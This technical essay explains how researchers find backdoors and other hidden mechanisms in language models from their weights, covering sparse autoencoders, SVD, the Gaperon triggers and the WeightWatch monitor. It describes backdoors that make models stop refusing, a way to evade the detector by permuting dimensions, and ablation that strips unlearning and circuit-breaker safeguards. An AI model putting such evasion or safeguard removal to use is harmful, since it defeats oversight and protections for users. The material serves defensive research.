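# Finding mechanisms that ordinary inputs never use by analysing a neural network's weights

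## Why a mechanism can be present in the weights and absent from every observed activation

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed. When the network runs on an input, the weights act on that input to produce intermediate values called activations, which differ from one input to the next. A language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, can have billions of weights and computes many thousands of activations for every word it processes.

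Interpretability research tries to explain how a network turns input into output, mostly by studying activations, the values inside the network as it runs. Researchers record these values on a large collection of texts and look for patterns they can name. This method can describe only the computations those texts trigger. A network may also contain other mechanisms, where a mechanism is a part of the weights that performs one identifiable computation. A mechanism is unexercised if it has no effect on any text in the collection but would affect some text outside it. The standard example is a backdoor, a conditional behaviour that somebody planted during training. The model acts normally until a secret phrase appears, then does what the attacker wanted. Texts without the phrase will not show the behaviour, however many the researchers collect. The weights that produce it are still in the model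 file, so some methods start from the weights instead. It is less clear how far these methods can work without data.

### What happens inside a language model, and how researchers describe it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Gaperon-8B, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and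 colleagues, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at each position.

The 4,096 numbers generally do not each stand for one thing, such as "this text is French". Researchers suspect that networks use superposition, in which they represent more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap. This works as long as only a few features are present at once, because the overlaps then rarely do harm. Superposition also means that nobody can read the features off the coordinates one by one.

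Researchers usually fit a dictionary of directions to recorded activations, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an SAE as an encoder E, which maps an activation vector h to a much longer vector z = E(h), and a decoder D, which maps z back to an approximation ĥ = D(z). Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty, often on the sum of the absolute values in z, which pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space, and a researcher names it by looking at the texts on which it is active. The method therefore uses data twice, first to fit the dictionary to activations from a chosen collection of texts and again to name its entries.

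### A network with one idle unit

A very small network shows what such a dictionary misses. It has three inputs x = (x1, x2, x3), three internal units h and one output y:

W = diag(2, 1, 0.5), h = Wx, y = h1 + h2 + 10·max(0, h3 − 1)

The matrix W doubles the first input, copies the second and halves the third. The output is the sum of the first two units plus ten times any amount by which the third unit exceeds 1. Suppose x3 = 0 in every ordinary input.

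| Input x | Units h | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
| (3, 2, 0) | (6, 2, 0) | 8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0.5) | 3 |
| (1, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| (1, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 2) | 13 |

Only the top two rows are ordinary inputs. On ordinary inputs h3 is always 0, so recording more of them would not reveal the mechanism. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which recorded activations vary most, returns two directions and reports no variance along the third. In a sparse autoencoder trained on these activations, the encoder weights on h3 always multiply zero, so they receive no gradient, and the decoder learns to return zero for h3. The mechanism is still visible in the weights, because the third row of W contains the entry 0.5. Since h3 is half of x3 and has to exceed 1, the unit affects the output only when x3 exceeds 2.

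The third and fourth rows of the table show that an input can activate a direction too weakly to change the output. An input with x3 = 1 activates the third direction, and a method that records activations would detect h3 = 0.5, but the output stays at 3. A dataset with a few such inputs would show that the unit exists but not what it does.

The data-coverage limit applies to any method whose result depends only on the activations that a network produces on a set of inputs D. If the network is changed in a way that leaves those activations the same, the method must return the same result. In the toy network, changing the factor 10 to −10 or 0 leaves every activation on ordinary inputs the same, so no such method applied to ordinary inputs can distinguish the network with the hidden behaviour from a harmless one. The same is true of any change to the third column of W, which is always multiplied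 by zero on ordinary inputs. In a larger model, these methods cannot detect what a matrix does to directions outside the span of the inputs it receives on D.

Whether a set of activations reveals a mechanism depends more on the kind of inputs collected than on the number. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reach good reconstruction on far fewer activations than large-scale practice uses, but that its individual features become reproducible across training runs only with more. Neither finding helps when the relevant inputs are missing altogether. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) gives an example from a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier research had found a direction in the activations of chat models that governs whether they refuse a request. SAEs trained on web text could not reconstruct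 that direction from a few interpretable latents. Kissane and colleagues' remedy was to train a new SAE on chat data, which they could do because they already knew to look for refusal.

Activation analysis can also miss a mechanism when the data contains only a few examples that trigger it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took a published model that refuses harmful requests unless a secret trigger is present, and applied PCA to its activations on a mixture of clean and triggered prompts. PCA separated the triggered prompts from the clean ones when the mixture contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10. They conclude that a sparse autoencoder also won't learn a backdoor feature unless backdoor activations make up a sizeable share of its training data.

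### Three questions that a weight matrix does not answer equally well

Suppose an auditor has the toy network's weights but no inputs. The auditor might want to know whether a mechanism is present, what it does, and which real input activates it. The answers to these questions come from different sources, but the questions are easy to confuse because all three can be answered quickly for the toy network.

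W alone shows that something is there, but only in the weak sense that its third row is nonzero. Nothing in W marks this row as unusual. Its gain is the smallest of the three, so an auditor who ranked the rows by size would put the hidden unit last. The auditor needs some idea of what ordinary inputs look like to learn that they never use this unit.

The unit's effect on the output depends on the later weights, here the threshold of 1 and the factor of 10. In a real model, the path from an internal direction to the output may run through dozens of layers, and the effect may depend on everything else in the text. An experiment can also reveal the effect. Setting h3 to 2 by hand and running the rest of the network increases y by 10. This requires no triggering input, but the experimenter has to pick the right direction out of very many and push far enough along it. The weights are one source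 of candidate directions.

The condition "x3 greater than 2" fully describes what triggers the mechanism only because a person can set x3 directly. In a language model, the corresponding quantity would be the activation along a direction in the residual stream, and the auditor would have to find a text that makes the earlier layers push that value past the threshold. There may be many such texts, or possibly none. If there are none, the part does not count as an unexercised mechanism, because no possible input would give it an effect.

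### Backdoored models as test cases

When a hidden mechanism arises by accident, researchers have no known answer to check a method against. If the method finds nothing, it may have failed, or the model may have no hidden mechanism. Researchers get around this by planting a mechanism themselves, called a backdoor. They choose the trigger (the input pattern that switches it on) and the payload (the behaviour that results). They can then test a method on the model without revealing the trigger and compare its findings with what they planted. They usually measure how well the planting worked by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the payload.

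The behaviour a trigger sets off need not be dangerous. Gaperon's developers planted triggers during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. One trigger, a sequence of three Latin words (nine tokens), makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. Kulumba and colleagues give two reasons for preferring harmless behaviour like this. Planting harmful behaviour can degrade the model even on inputs that don't contain the trigger. A language switch is also easier to measure than harmfulness, because it can be measured as the difference between the scores of typical French and typical English tokens.

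The tests also show why searching for a single trigger can mislead. The three words in their original order worked on 98.9 percent of prompts, but four of the five other orders worked on at least 96 percent, and only the full reversal fell to about 70 percent. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries left only 12 percent of prompts leaning towards French. The planted behaviour therefore responds to a wider set of related inputs than its designers chose, and a method that finds a reordered version has found a real trigger.

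A planted backdoor is a stand-in for a mechanism that training produced by accident. It is probably sharper and easier to find, because its author wanted it to work nearly every time. Kulumba and colleagues warn against generalising from a fixed phrase and a language switch to other kinds of backdoor.

### Activations can also contain too much

Activations can leave out mechanisms that the data never triggers. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, Apollo Research, January 2025) argues that activations also contain things that do not belong to the model. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe how the recorded values are distributed, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. Methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation find features of the activations, and these are not guaranteed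 to match the features of the model.

Their simplest case also applies to the toy network. Suppose that x2 equals x1 squared in every ordinary input. The recorded activations then lie on a curve, h2 = h1²/4, and someone analysing them will find that curve and may well treat it as meaningful. But the network doesn't use the curve, because it adds h1 and h2 whether or not they are related. Only their sum affects the output here, so a direction such as h1 − h2 shows up in the activations but has no effect downstream.

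Another of their examples concerns the sparsity that SAEs aim for. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each kind of object, because then only one latent is active at a time, whereas two would be active if it learned colours and shapes. These latents do not match the way the model computes. Nobody can tell from the activations alone which description is right, because the model may not use the sparsest one.

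*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, for dictionary methods in general, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the activation dataset without further assumptions. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model and a dataset of sentences in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit that is active on every sentence might encode "doctor" or "male". The data are consistent with both readings, but only one would mean that the model is biased.

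Several readers of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post replied that the problem is real but fixable, because researchers can test whether a feature belongs to the model by changing it during a run and checking whether the output changes as expected. This is a fair reply, and there is evidence that sorting features this way works. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scores SAE features separately for how well they describe the input and how much they affect the model's output. Features with high output scores steered the model's text far better, while features with high input scores steered it poorly even when they looked relevant to the concept.

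Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that such a test gives some evidence about whether a feature has causal effects, but cannot easily distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction close to one. They added that anyone who uses the model's downstream computations to choose the features has already conceded the main claim. They did not claim that their argument was conclusive, and pointed to the "may be" in their title. On surplus structure, the repliers seem to have the stronger argument for practical purposes, since each feature that an analysis proposes can be tested. Their reply is much weaker against the data-coverage limit, because the dictionary for the toy network has no entry for the third unit, which leaves nothing to test.

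Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that the weights contain the model's whole functional structure, and one remedy they suggest is to decompose the weights directly. Bushnaq and others have since developed this into parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into a sum of simple parts so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

### What a hidden mechanism looks like when someone dissects it

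In the toy network, the hidden behaviour has its own unit and output weight, but real backdoors may be less separate from the rest of the network. Two research groups with overlapping members have analysed the Gaperon triggers using activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the trigger uses its own attention heads. They compared runs containing the real trigger with runs containing fake Latin phrases of the same length, and ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the difference. They repeated this without a trigger, comparing text that followed a French or German passage with text that followed an English one. They then measured the overlap between the two resulting lists of ten heads with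 the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. Across the models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

The overlap is large, but one check gave mixed results. Removing the shared heads badly damaged the models' German, both with and without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The paper attributes this to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which makes French something like a default.

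Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer. Heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the nine tokens into a signal at the last token position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3 percent of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where it is hard to detect. Probes, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English using the residual stream, classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, although corrupting the last position at any layer abolished the switch to French. The MLP of the last layer, which supplies about 63 percent of the effect, turns the signal into French output and handles the signal from natural French text in the same way.

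The paper describes the middle stretch as a signal travelling in a subspace orthogonal to the model's French direction. This is the weaker part of the paper, because its own check found that the French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is most hidden, so there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The paper still shows that French probes miss a signal that matters. The two papers' results also disagree slightly. Three of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in both lists for French lie in layers 27 and 30, inside the stretch where Kulumba and colleagues found almost nothing contributing constructively. This may be because the two studies corrupted their inputs differently and used different measures of the output.

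They agree that the trigger ends by activating parts that the model already uses for French. A mechanism that ordinary inputs never use may therefore be an unusual way of activating parts that they do use. The toy network imitates this if the hidden unit feeds the second one, so that h2 = x2 + 10·max(0, 0.5·x3 − 1), and y is h1 + h2. The payload then passes through a unit that every ordinary input uses, and only the recogniser is idle. An auditor who searched Gaperon's weights for a separate block that writes French would find the normal French-writing parts. The new part of the weights detects three Latin words, and in this model it is spread thinly over many heads.

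Both studies needed the trigger, because they began by running the model on it. Lasnier and colleagues say it is still an open question whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms in the same way.

### How data come back into methods that start from weights

A method that starts from the weights may still depend on data at a later step. This dependence takes four forms, and each partly reintroduces the data-coverage limit.

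Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, but it still depends on inputs, because training chooses among the many possible splits by checking which parts the model needs on which inputs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) explains that when those inputs are narrow, their activations span only a subspace. The fit constrains the parts inside that subspace and leaves them arbitrary in every other direction, which is where a mechanism that those inputs never use acts.

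Calibration uses inputs or clean models to establish the normal range of a measurement. Zhong and Raghunathan compute a set of directions from weights alone, then measure how strongly a running model's activations align with them. To judge whether an alignment is unusually strong, they take the normal range from two public collections of chat conversations, WildChat and UltraChat. Calibration depends less on data than fitting does, because the directions exist whether or not the data activate them, and the data only set the threshold for raising an alarm.

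Understanding a mechanism's weights does not always reveal what the mechanism represents. One commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post argued that a person could completely understand the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it was safe without knowing what A and B are. In the toy network, the third input is simply called "x3". To say that x3 stands for a password, someone has to connect it with the world, usually by finding inputs that activate it. If ordinary text contains none, researchers can find the mechanism in the weights and still be unable to label it, unless its direction happens to line up with entries in the model's vocabulary.

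The last way to find such a mechanism is to compare the model with a trusted reference model. Zhong and Raghunathan obtain their directions by subtracting the weights of a base model from those of a model fine-tuned from it (trained further on a smaller set of examples), which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. When they tried to do without the base model, detection ranged from perfect for some models to nearly random for others. The base model stands in for a large body of ordinary data, because its weights reflect what ordinary training produces. But a backdoor that was already in the base model, and that fine-tuning left unchanged, cancels out in the subtraction. Gaperon acquired its triggers during pretraining, so even its earliest finished version has them, and there is no clean earlier model to subtract.

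## Singular vectors of weight matrices and of fine-tuning changes

Someone who has a weight matrix and no texts can still list the directions the matrix responds to, and how strongly it responds to each. Singular value decomposition (SVD) produces this list exactly, for any matrix, without running the model. For a matrix W that turns a vector a into Wa, it is

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The columns of V (v₁, v₂ and so on) are input directions, the columns of U (u₁, u₂ and so on) are output directions, and the diagonal entries σ of Σ are gains, sorted from largest to smallest. The v's all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same holds for the u's. Multiplying a by W takes how far a points along each v, multiplies it by the matching σ, and adds that much of the matching u to the output.

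In a transformer, the space these directions lie in depends on the matrix. An attention head applies two matrices in turn to the vectors it moves between positions. Their product maps residual-stream vectors to residual-stream vectors, so both its v's and its u's are directions in the residual stream. The last matrix of an MLP, the down-projection, takes the MLP's internal units as input, so only its u's lie in the residual stream. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, read each triple (v, u, σ) as a trigger, a write and a strength. Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak, in an ICML 2026 paper, similarly treat each triple as a unit made of a detector and an effector.

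The toy network's matrix W is already diagonal, so U and V are both the identity matrix and the gains are its diagonal entries, 2, 1 and 0.5. The SVD therefore shows no more than the rows of W did. It lists the idle direction last and doesn't reveal the threshold or the payload behind it. The vector v₃ is a "trigger" only in the sense that it points along x₃, whether or not any real input does.

### Reading a direction as a list of words

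Researchers have tried to label an output direction u without running any text. They multiply u by the model's final matrix, which scores every possible next token, and use the highest-scoring tokens as the label. Beren Millidge and Sid Black popularised this in their 2022 post *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable*. They found that the top tokens for singular vectors of MLP and attention matrices often formed recognisable clusters, and that they could edit the matrices along these directions. Guy Dar and colleagues made a similar case in 2023 for projecting transformer weights into the vocabulary more generally.

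The method needs no inputs, but it assumes that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream reaches the final matrix unchanged. In a deep network, dozens of later layers can alter it first. Manvi and Tajreen measured how much this matters in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They scaled a unit output direction by two, added it to the residual stream while the model ran on up to eight short texts, and recorded how each token's score changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the scores predicted by the vocabulary projection. A correlation of 1 would mean that the projection ranks the tokens in the same order as the measured changes.

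| Layers | MLP output directions | Attention output directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

For MLPs in the first six layers, then, the word list is almost useless for predicting what the direction does. This is a problem for anyone looking for backdoors. In Gaperon, the heads that recognise the Latin trigger sit in early layers, and their signal becomes French only at the end of the network. The vocabulary projection of those heads may well show nothing French, though nobody seems to have checked.

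Models that connect images with text are better suited to this kind of labelling. One such model, CLIP, maps pictures and captions into a shared space, where a photograph of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog". In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed attention heads in CLIP's image encoder without using any images. They studied the last four layers of a version with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, where each head's combined matrix has 64 singular directions. They projected each direction into the shared space and compared it with the text encoder's vectors for a large pool of concept phrases.

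Labelling a direction with only its nearest phrase can mislead. If the direction stands for "a red apple" and the pool has only "red" and "apple", the label loses half the meaning. Gentile and colleagues write each direction as a sum of a few phrases with positive coefficients, adding one phrase at a time. At each step they score each candidate by how well it matches the part of the direction still unexplained, plus a constant times its average similarity to the phrases already chosen. The second term makes the label more coherent but somewhat less accurate. With five phrases, the strongest direction of one head in the last layer was labelled "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases, while a head one layer earlier gave "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

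They tested how faithfully these labels reconstruct the direction and how easy they are to interpret, and compared their algorithm with simpler ones. They also changed the gains of selected directions, and report that this reduced the model's reliance on spurious cues and improved classification without retraining. So the labels correspond to something the model uses, at least in the layers nearest the output, where the vocabulary projection also worked best in Gemma.

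Gentile and colleagues call their method data-free, which is correct for the decomposition. The labels, however, can contain only phrases in the pool, and their meaning comes from a text encoder trained on captioned images. A direction for something missing from the pool would get a misleading label or a poor reconstruction, though the reconstruction error would at least be a warning. Gentile and colleagues also note that a direction's contribution depends on the attention scores and on how well the input lines up with the direction's reading side, neither of which is available without an image.

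### Asking which directions matter

Gemma-2-2B has seven matrices per layer, each with hundreds or thousands of singular directions. That is far too many for a person to read, so any practical method has to choose among them, and that choice usually relies on inputs again.

Manvi and Tajreen chose directions by how much of the matrix's actual output each one accounts for. They cut each matrix into blocks of adjacent columns, 512 wide by default, applied SVD to each block and kept the two strongest directions. They ran 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model. For each token they computed the share of the squared length of the matrix's output that lies along the direction u, then averaged the shares and subtracted the same quantity for a random direction. In layer 12, the blockwise directions scored 0.122 on the down-projection matrix, compared with 0.015 for directions from an SVD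 of the whole matrix. On the attention output matrix, the scores were 0.202 and 0.090.

They conclude that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly, but the comparison appears to favour blocks for a reason unrelated to the model. The score seems to be a mean over directions, and directions from one SVD are perpendicular, so their shares of the output can sum to at most 1. The default settings give the down-projection 36 directions, so the mean cannot exceed about 0.028. Directions from different blocks may nearly coincide, and each is then credited with the same output. If this reading is right, the eight whole-matrix directions for attention output in layer 12 together account for about 70 percent of the matrix's output, which is a rather good summary.

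The main result, that all 182 combinations of matrix and layer passed the suite, also deserves caution. The software searched over block sizes and kept the best passing trial. The check on word scores passed at a rank correlation of only 0.05, and was optional for the first six layers. Two of the seven matrices failed in their raw form, and Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with substitutes computed from activations on the text. For those two, the data helped define the matrix being decomposed as well as score it.

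Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, let a task choose the directions. They fold each layer's constant terms into its matrices so that SVD covers the whole linear operation, and attach to every direction a mask m between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 passes on the direction's value from the original prompt. A mask of 0 replaces it with the value from a corrupted prompt, which is similar but has a different right answer. Training then adjusts the masks to minimise

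KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ · (sum of the masks)

The KL term measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's, and the other term pushes the masks to zero. The tasks were small, standard ones, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name or working out which of two people receives something. A sparse set of directions reproduced the model's behaviour. Attention heads that earlier research had treated as single units had several overlapping functions along different directions. Scaling one direction could shift the prediction between "he" and "she".

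This is good evidence that singular directions can be useful units, but the data-coverage limit fully applies to the method. If neither the original nor the corrupted prompts produce any activation along a direction, its mask has no effect on the predictions, so the penalty drives the mask to zero. A mechanism that these prompts never use therefore gets the same mask as a direction that does nothing.

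### Why the directions need not be mechanisms

Suppose a matrix W detects two features and writes each to its own output. The rows of W are the features' input directions, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. The SVD of W has gains of about 1.22 and 0.71. Its strongest input direction is (0.866, 0.5), exactly halfway between the two features, and the other is perpendicular to it. The output directions are the sum and the difference of the two outputs. The decomposition is exact, but neither pair of input and output directions matches a single feature, because singular vectors have to be perpendicular and the features' input directions are not.

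The problem gets worse with real superposition. If three features lie 120 degrees apart in the same two dimensions, the matrix has three rows but only two singular directions with nonzero gain. Both gains equal √1.5, and because they are equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in that plane is a valid answer. The SVD therefore returns an arbitrary pair of axes, even though the weights contain three clear detectors.

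An SVD also treats each matrix separately, so a mechanism that spans several layers appears as unconnected fragments in several lists. In Gaperon, many heads together recognise the trigger, so an auditor would need to spot dozens of faint entries and guess that they belong together. A direction's gain measures only how strongly one matrix amplifies it. A direction with a high gain may receive tiny activations, or later layers may not use what it writes. In the toy network, the direction with the lowest gain has the largest effect once it passes the threshold.

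### Bilinear layers

Part of the difficulty comes from the nonlinearity between an MLP's matrices, such as the threshold in the toy network. There is a kind of MLP for which the weights can be analysed exactly anyway. A bilinear layer multiplies the input x by two matrices A and B, multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and passes the products to an output matrix. Choose any output direction, and let cₖ be the weight it gives to the k-th product. The output along that direction is

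Σ cₖ (aₖ·x)(bₖ·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = ½ Σ cₖ (aₖbₖᵀ + bₖaₖᵀ)

and aₖ and bₖ are the k-th rows of A and B. The matrix Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and the output equals Σ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)². This formula holds for every input, including inputs nobody has ever tried.

A bilinear version of the toy network computes y = x₁x₂ + 10x₃², where x₃ is again zero on ordinary inputs. The eigenvalues of Q are 10, 0.5 and −0.5. The eigenvector for 10 is the x₃ axis, and the other two are the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂. Ranking by the size of the eigenvalues now puts the idle mechanism first and gives its true effect on the output, without using any inputs.

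But if the coefficient were 0.1 instead of 10, the idle direction would drop to last place, and an input with x₃ = 10 would still add 10 to the output. The eigenvalue measures how much effect an input of a given size has, and only the earlier layers and the possible texts determine which sizes occur. The analysis is also exact only for one layer at a time. Composing layers produces polynomials of higher degree, and attention and normalisation add further nonlinearities. Most language models in use do not have bilinear layers. Gemma's MLPs are similar in that they multiply two results entry by entry, but one of the two first passes through a nonlinear function. Manvi and Tajreen replaced this nonlinear factor with its average over their text, which is one of the places where they needed data.

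### Subtracting the base model

The SVD of a full weight matrix lists everything the matrix does, and a hidden mechanism may be anywhere in the list. If the auditor also has the model from before fine-tuning, subtracting its weights removes most of the list. Suppose the toy network had W = diag(2, 1, 0) before fine-tuning changed it to diag(2, 1, 0.5). The difference is diag(0, 0, 0.5), so the idle direction, which ranks last in the SVD of the fine-tuned matrix, is the only one with a nonzero singular value in the SVD of the difference.

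Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitoring method, WeightWatch, on this idea. ΔW is the fine-tuned weight matrix minus the base matrix. For any input activation a, the fine-tuned layer's output differs from the base layer's by ΔW·a, so the output directions of ΔW with the largest gains are the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output.

They give a simple argument for why a training example should leave a direction in the weights. Suppose gradient descent adjusts a matrix M to fit one example, which always gives M the same input vector v. The loss depends on M only through Mv, so its gradient with respect to M is a column vector times vᵀ. The sum of all the steps has the same form, so the total change is a single input-output pair with v as its input direction. Real fine-tuning uses many examples and changes the layers below at the same time, so the argument is only a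 motivation. It does suggest that a behaviour that recurs in nearly the same form throughout the fine-tuning data, as a trigger does, will leave a strong and compact trace.

For each layer, WeightWatch computes ΔW for the two matrices that write to the residual stream (the attention output matrix and the MLP's down-projection). It keeps the 20 output directions with the largest gains from each matrix, or 40 per layer. The model then runs on ordinary conversations, and after each layer the method computes the cosine similarity between every token's residual stream and each direction. It records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction, separately for the user's text and the model's. A later input raises an alarm if any token's similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01, and the range then widens to include the new value. The last three layers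 are left out because their values were numerically unstable.

Zhong and Raghunathan prove a bound on false alarms. If n − 1 ordinary values for one direction and a new value come from the same source, each of the n values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one sets a new maximum with probability 1/n. The same holds for a new minimum. Across t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is about 4.4 percent for 1,000 directions and 45,000 conversations. The bound requires new traffic to resemble the old, and there is no matching bound on misses. A trigger whose activations stay inside the normal range goes unnoticed, no matter how many conversations are used for calibration.

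### How well the alarm works on planted backdoors

The test models refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. Some came from published collections, where their makers had planted the backdoor with LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by learning only a small, low-rank change to each matrix) or by poisoning the human-feedback stage of training, which uses the PPO algorithm. Zhong and Raghunathan made others themselves by fine-tuning all the weights. For calibration they used 50,000 conversations from WildChat and UltraChat, and held out the last tenth to measure false alarms. The latest version of their paper reports the following figures, with the triggers named after published attack recipes.

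| Fine-tuning | Trigger type | Flagged from the prompt alone | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | badnet | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | ctba (two strings needed together) | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | mtba (several triggers) | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | sleeper | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | vpi | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | badnet (15 models) | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
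| All weights | ctba (15 models) | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | mtba (15 models) | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| PPO | badnet (5 models) | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

The paper's text summarises this as 93 to 100 percent, which leaves out the LoRA model with several triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that model's low result to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration chats and so widened the normal range. They trained a replacement with rarer triggers, and the share flagged from the prompt alone rose to 52.53 percent, but the share flagged by the end of the answer was 69.70 percent, barely higher than for the original model. Common trigger words seem to explain only part of the failure.

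BEAT, a detector that uses no weights, relies on the fact that attaching text with a trigger to a harmful request makes the model stop refusing. At a 2 percent false-alarm rate, it caught between 0.32 and 31.95 percent of triggered prompts on the five PPO models, against 98.72 to 100 percent for WeightWatch. The calibration chats include jailbreak attempts, which are hard for BEAT to distinguish from planted triggers. A simpler baseline flags inputs where the fine-tuned model's activations differ a lot in total from the base model's. It caught 97.44 percent on one model and 11.50 percent on another. Safety training also changes the activations on harmful prompts, so a large total difference could come from either safety training or a trigger, and telling them apart requires looking at separate directions.

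In one PPO model, the twelfth strongest direction in the attention output of layer 4 cleanly separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request is harmful. This is good evidence that the directions correspond to specific learned behaviours. An auditor who looked only at the strongest few directions of each matrix would have missed this one.

Most of the detection performance comes from the subtraction. Without it, detection from the prompt alone fell to 6.71 percent on one PPO model, with a false-alarm rate of nearly 10 percent. This is slightly worse than an alarm that fires equally often but ignores its input.

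How far these results apply to a real attack depends on the models. The fully fine-tuned ones learned from only 1,252 examples, half of which contained the trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what they learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow domain creates strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can use to identify the domain. They caution that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning. WeightWatch's detection rates also depended on the training data. An earlier set of models, trained on a small published dataset of uneven quality, often produced incoherent text, and the method flagged 56 percent of their answers for ctba and 73 percent for mtba. Retraining on cleaner data raised these figures to 100 and 93.33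 percent, with no change in the detector's basic idea. A backdoor might be much harder to detect if an attacker mixed a few triggered examples into a large, varied fine-tuning set, and these experiments don't test that.

An attacker who knows about the method can also evade it by reordering the model's internal dimensions consistently across all its matrices. The model behaves the same, but the subtraction becomes meaningless because corresponding entries no longer line up. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this and point out that the unusually large weight difference would reveal the tampering. The auditor would still not know what was hidden in the model.

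### Topics a model has been trained to forget

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a subject. The method applies here because questions on the forgotten subject should activate the directions that the unlearning changed. The method flagged 91 percent of answers to Harry Potter questions from a model that had unlearned the books, and 95.42 percent of answers on harmful topics from a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that scrambles the model's internal state when it starts producing harmful text. For Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous biology and hacking, it flagged only 36.21 percent. False alarms on the chat data stayed below 1.8 percent in all three cases.

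To set the normal range for these models, Zhong and Raghunathan first used another language model to remove conversations about the forgotten subject from the calibration data. This is reasonable in an experiment because it ensures that the test questions are new. But an auditor looking for unknown changes would not know which subject to remove.

They also ablated individual directions, removing them from the activations as the model ran. On Zephyr-RMU this restored 76.92 percent of the original performance on a test of hazardous biology and 38.61 percent on the matching test for cybersecurity. On the circuit-breaker model, starting the answer with a compliant sentence never worked as an attack by itself, but it succeeded on 82.08 percent of harmful requests when the directions were also removed. These interventions are stronger evidence than detection that fine-tuning introduced the behaviour,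 because detection could in principle rely on directions that merely correlate with it. The results also show that the analysis used to find a safety mechanism can be used to remove it.

### Does the method need no data?

Zhong and Raghunathan describe their approach as data-free, and they write in the caption of their first figure that it allows interpretation without training or calibration data. This is true of the directions, but the alarm needs a calibration set. In their section on auditing, they write that the method can detect only behaviours present in that set, so they cannot detect a backdoor if no text there contains its trigger.

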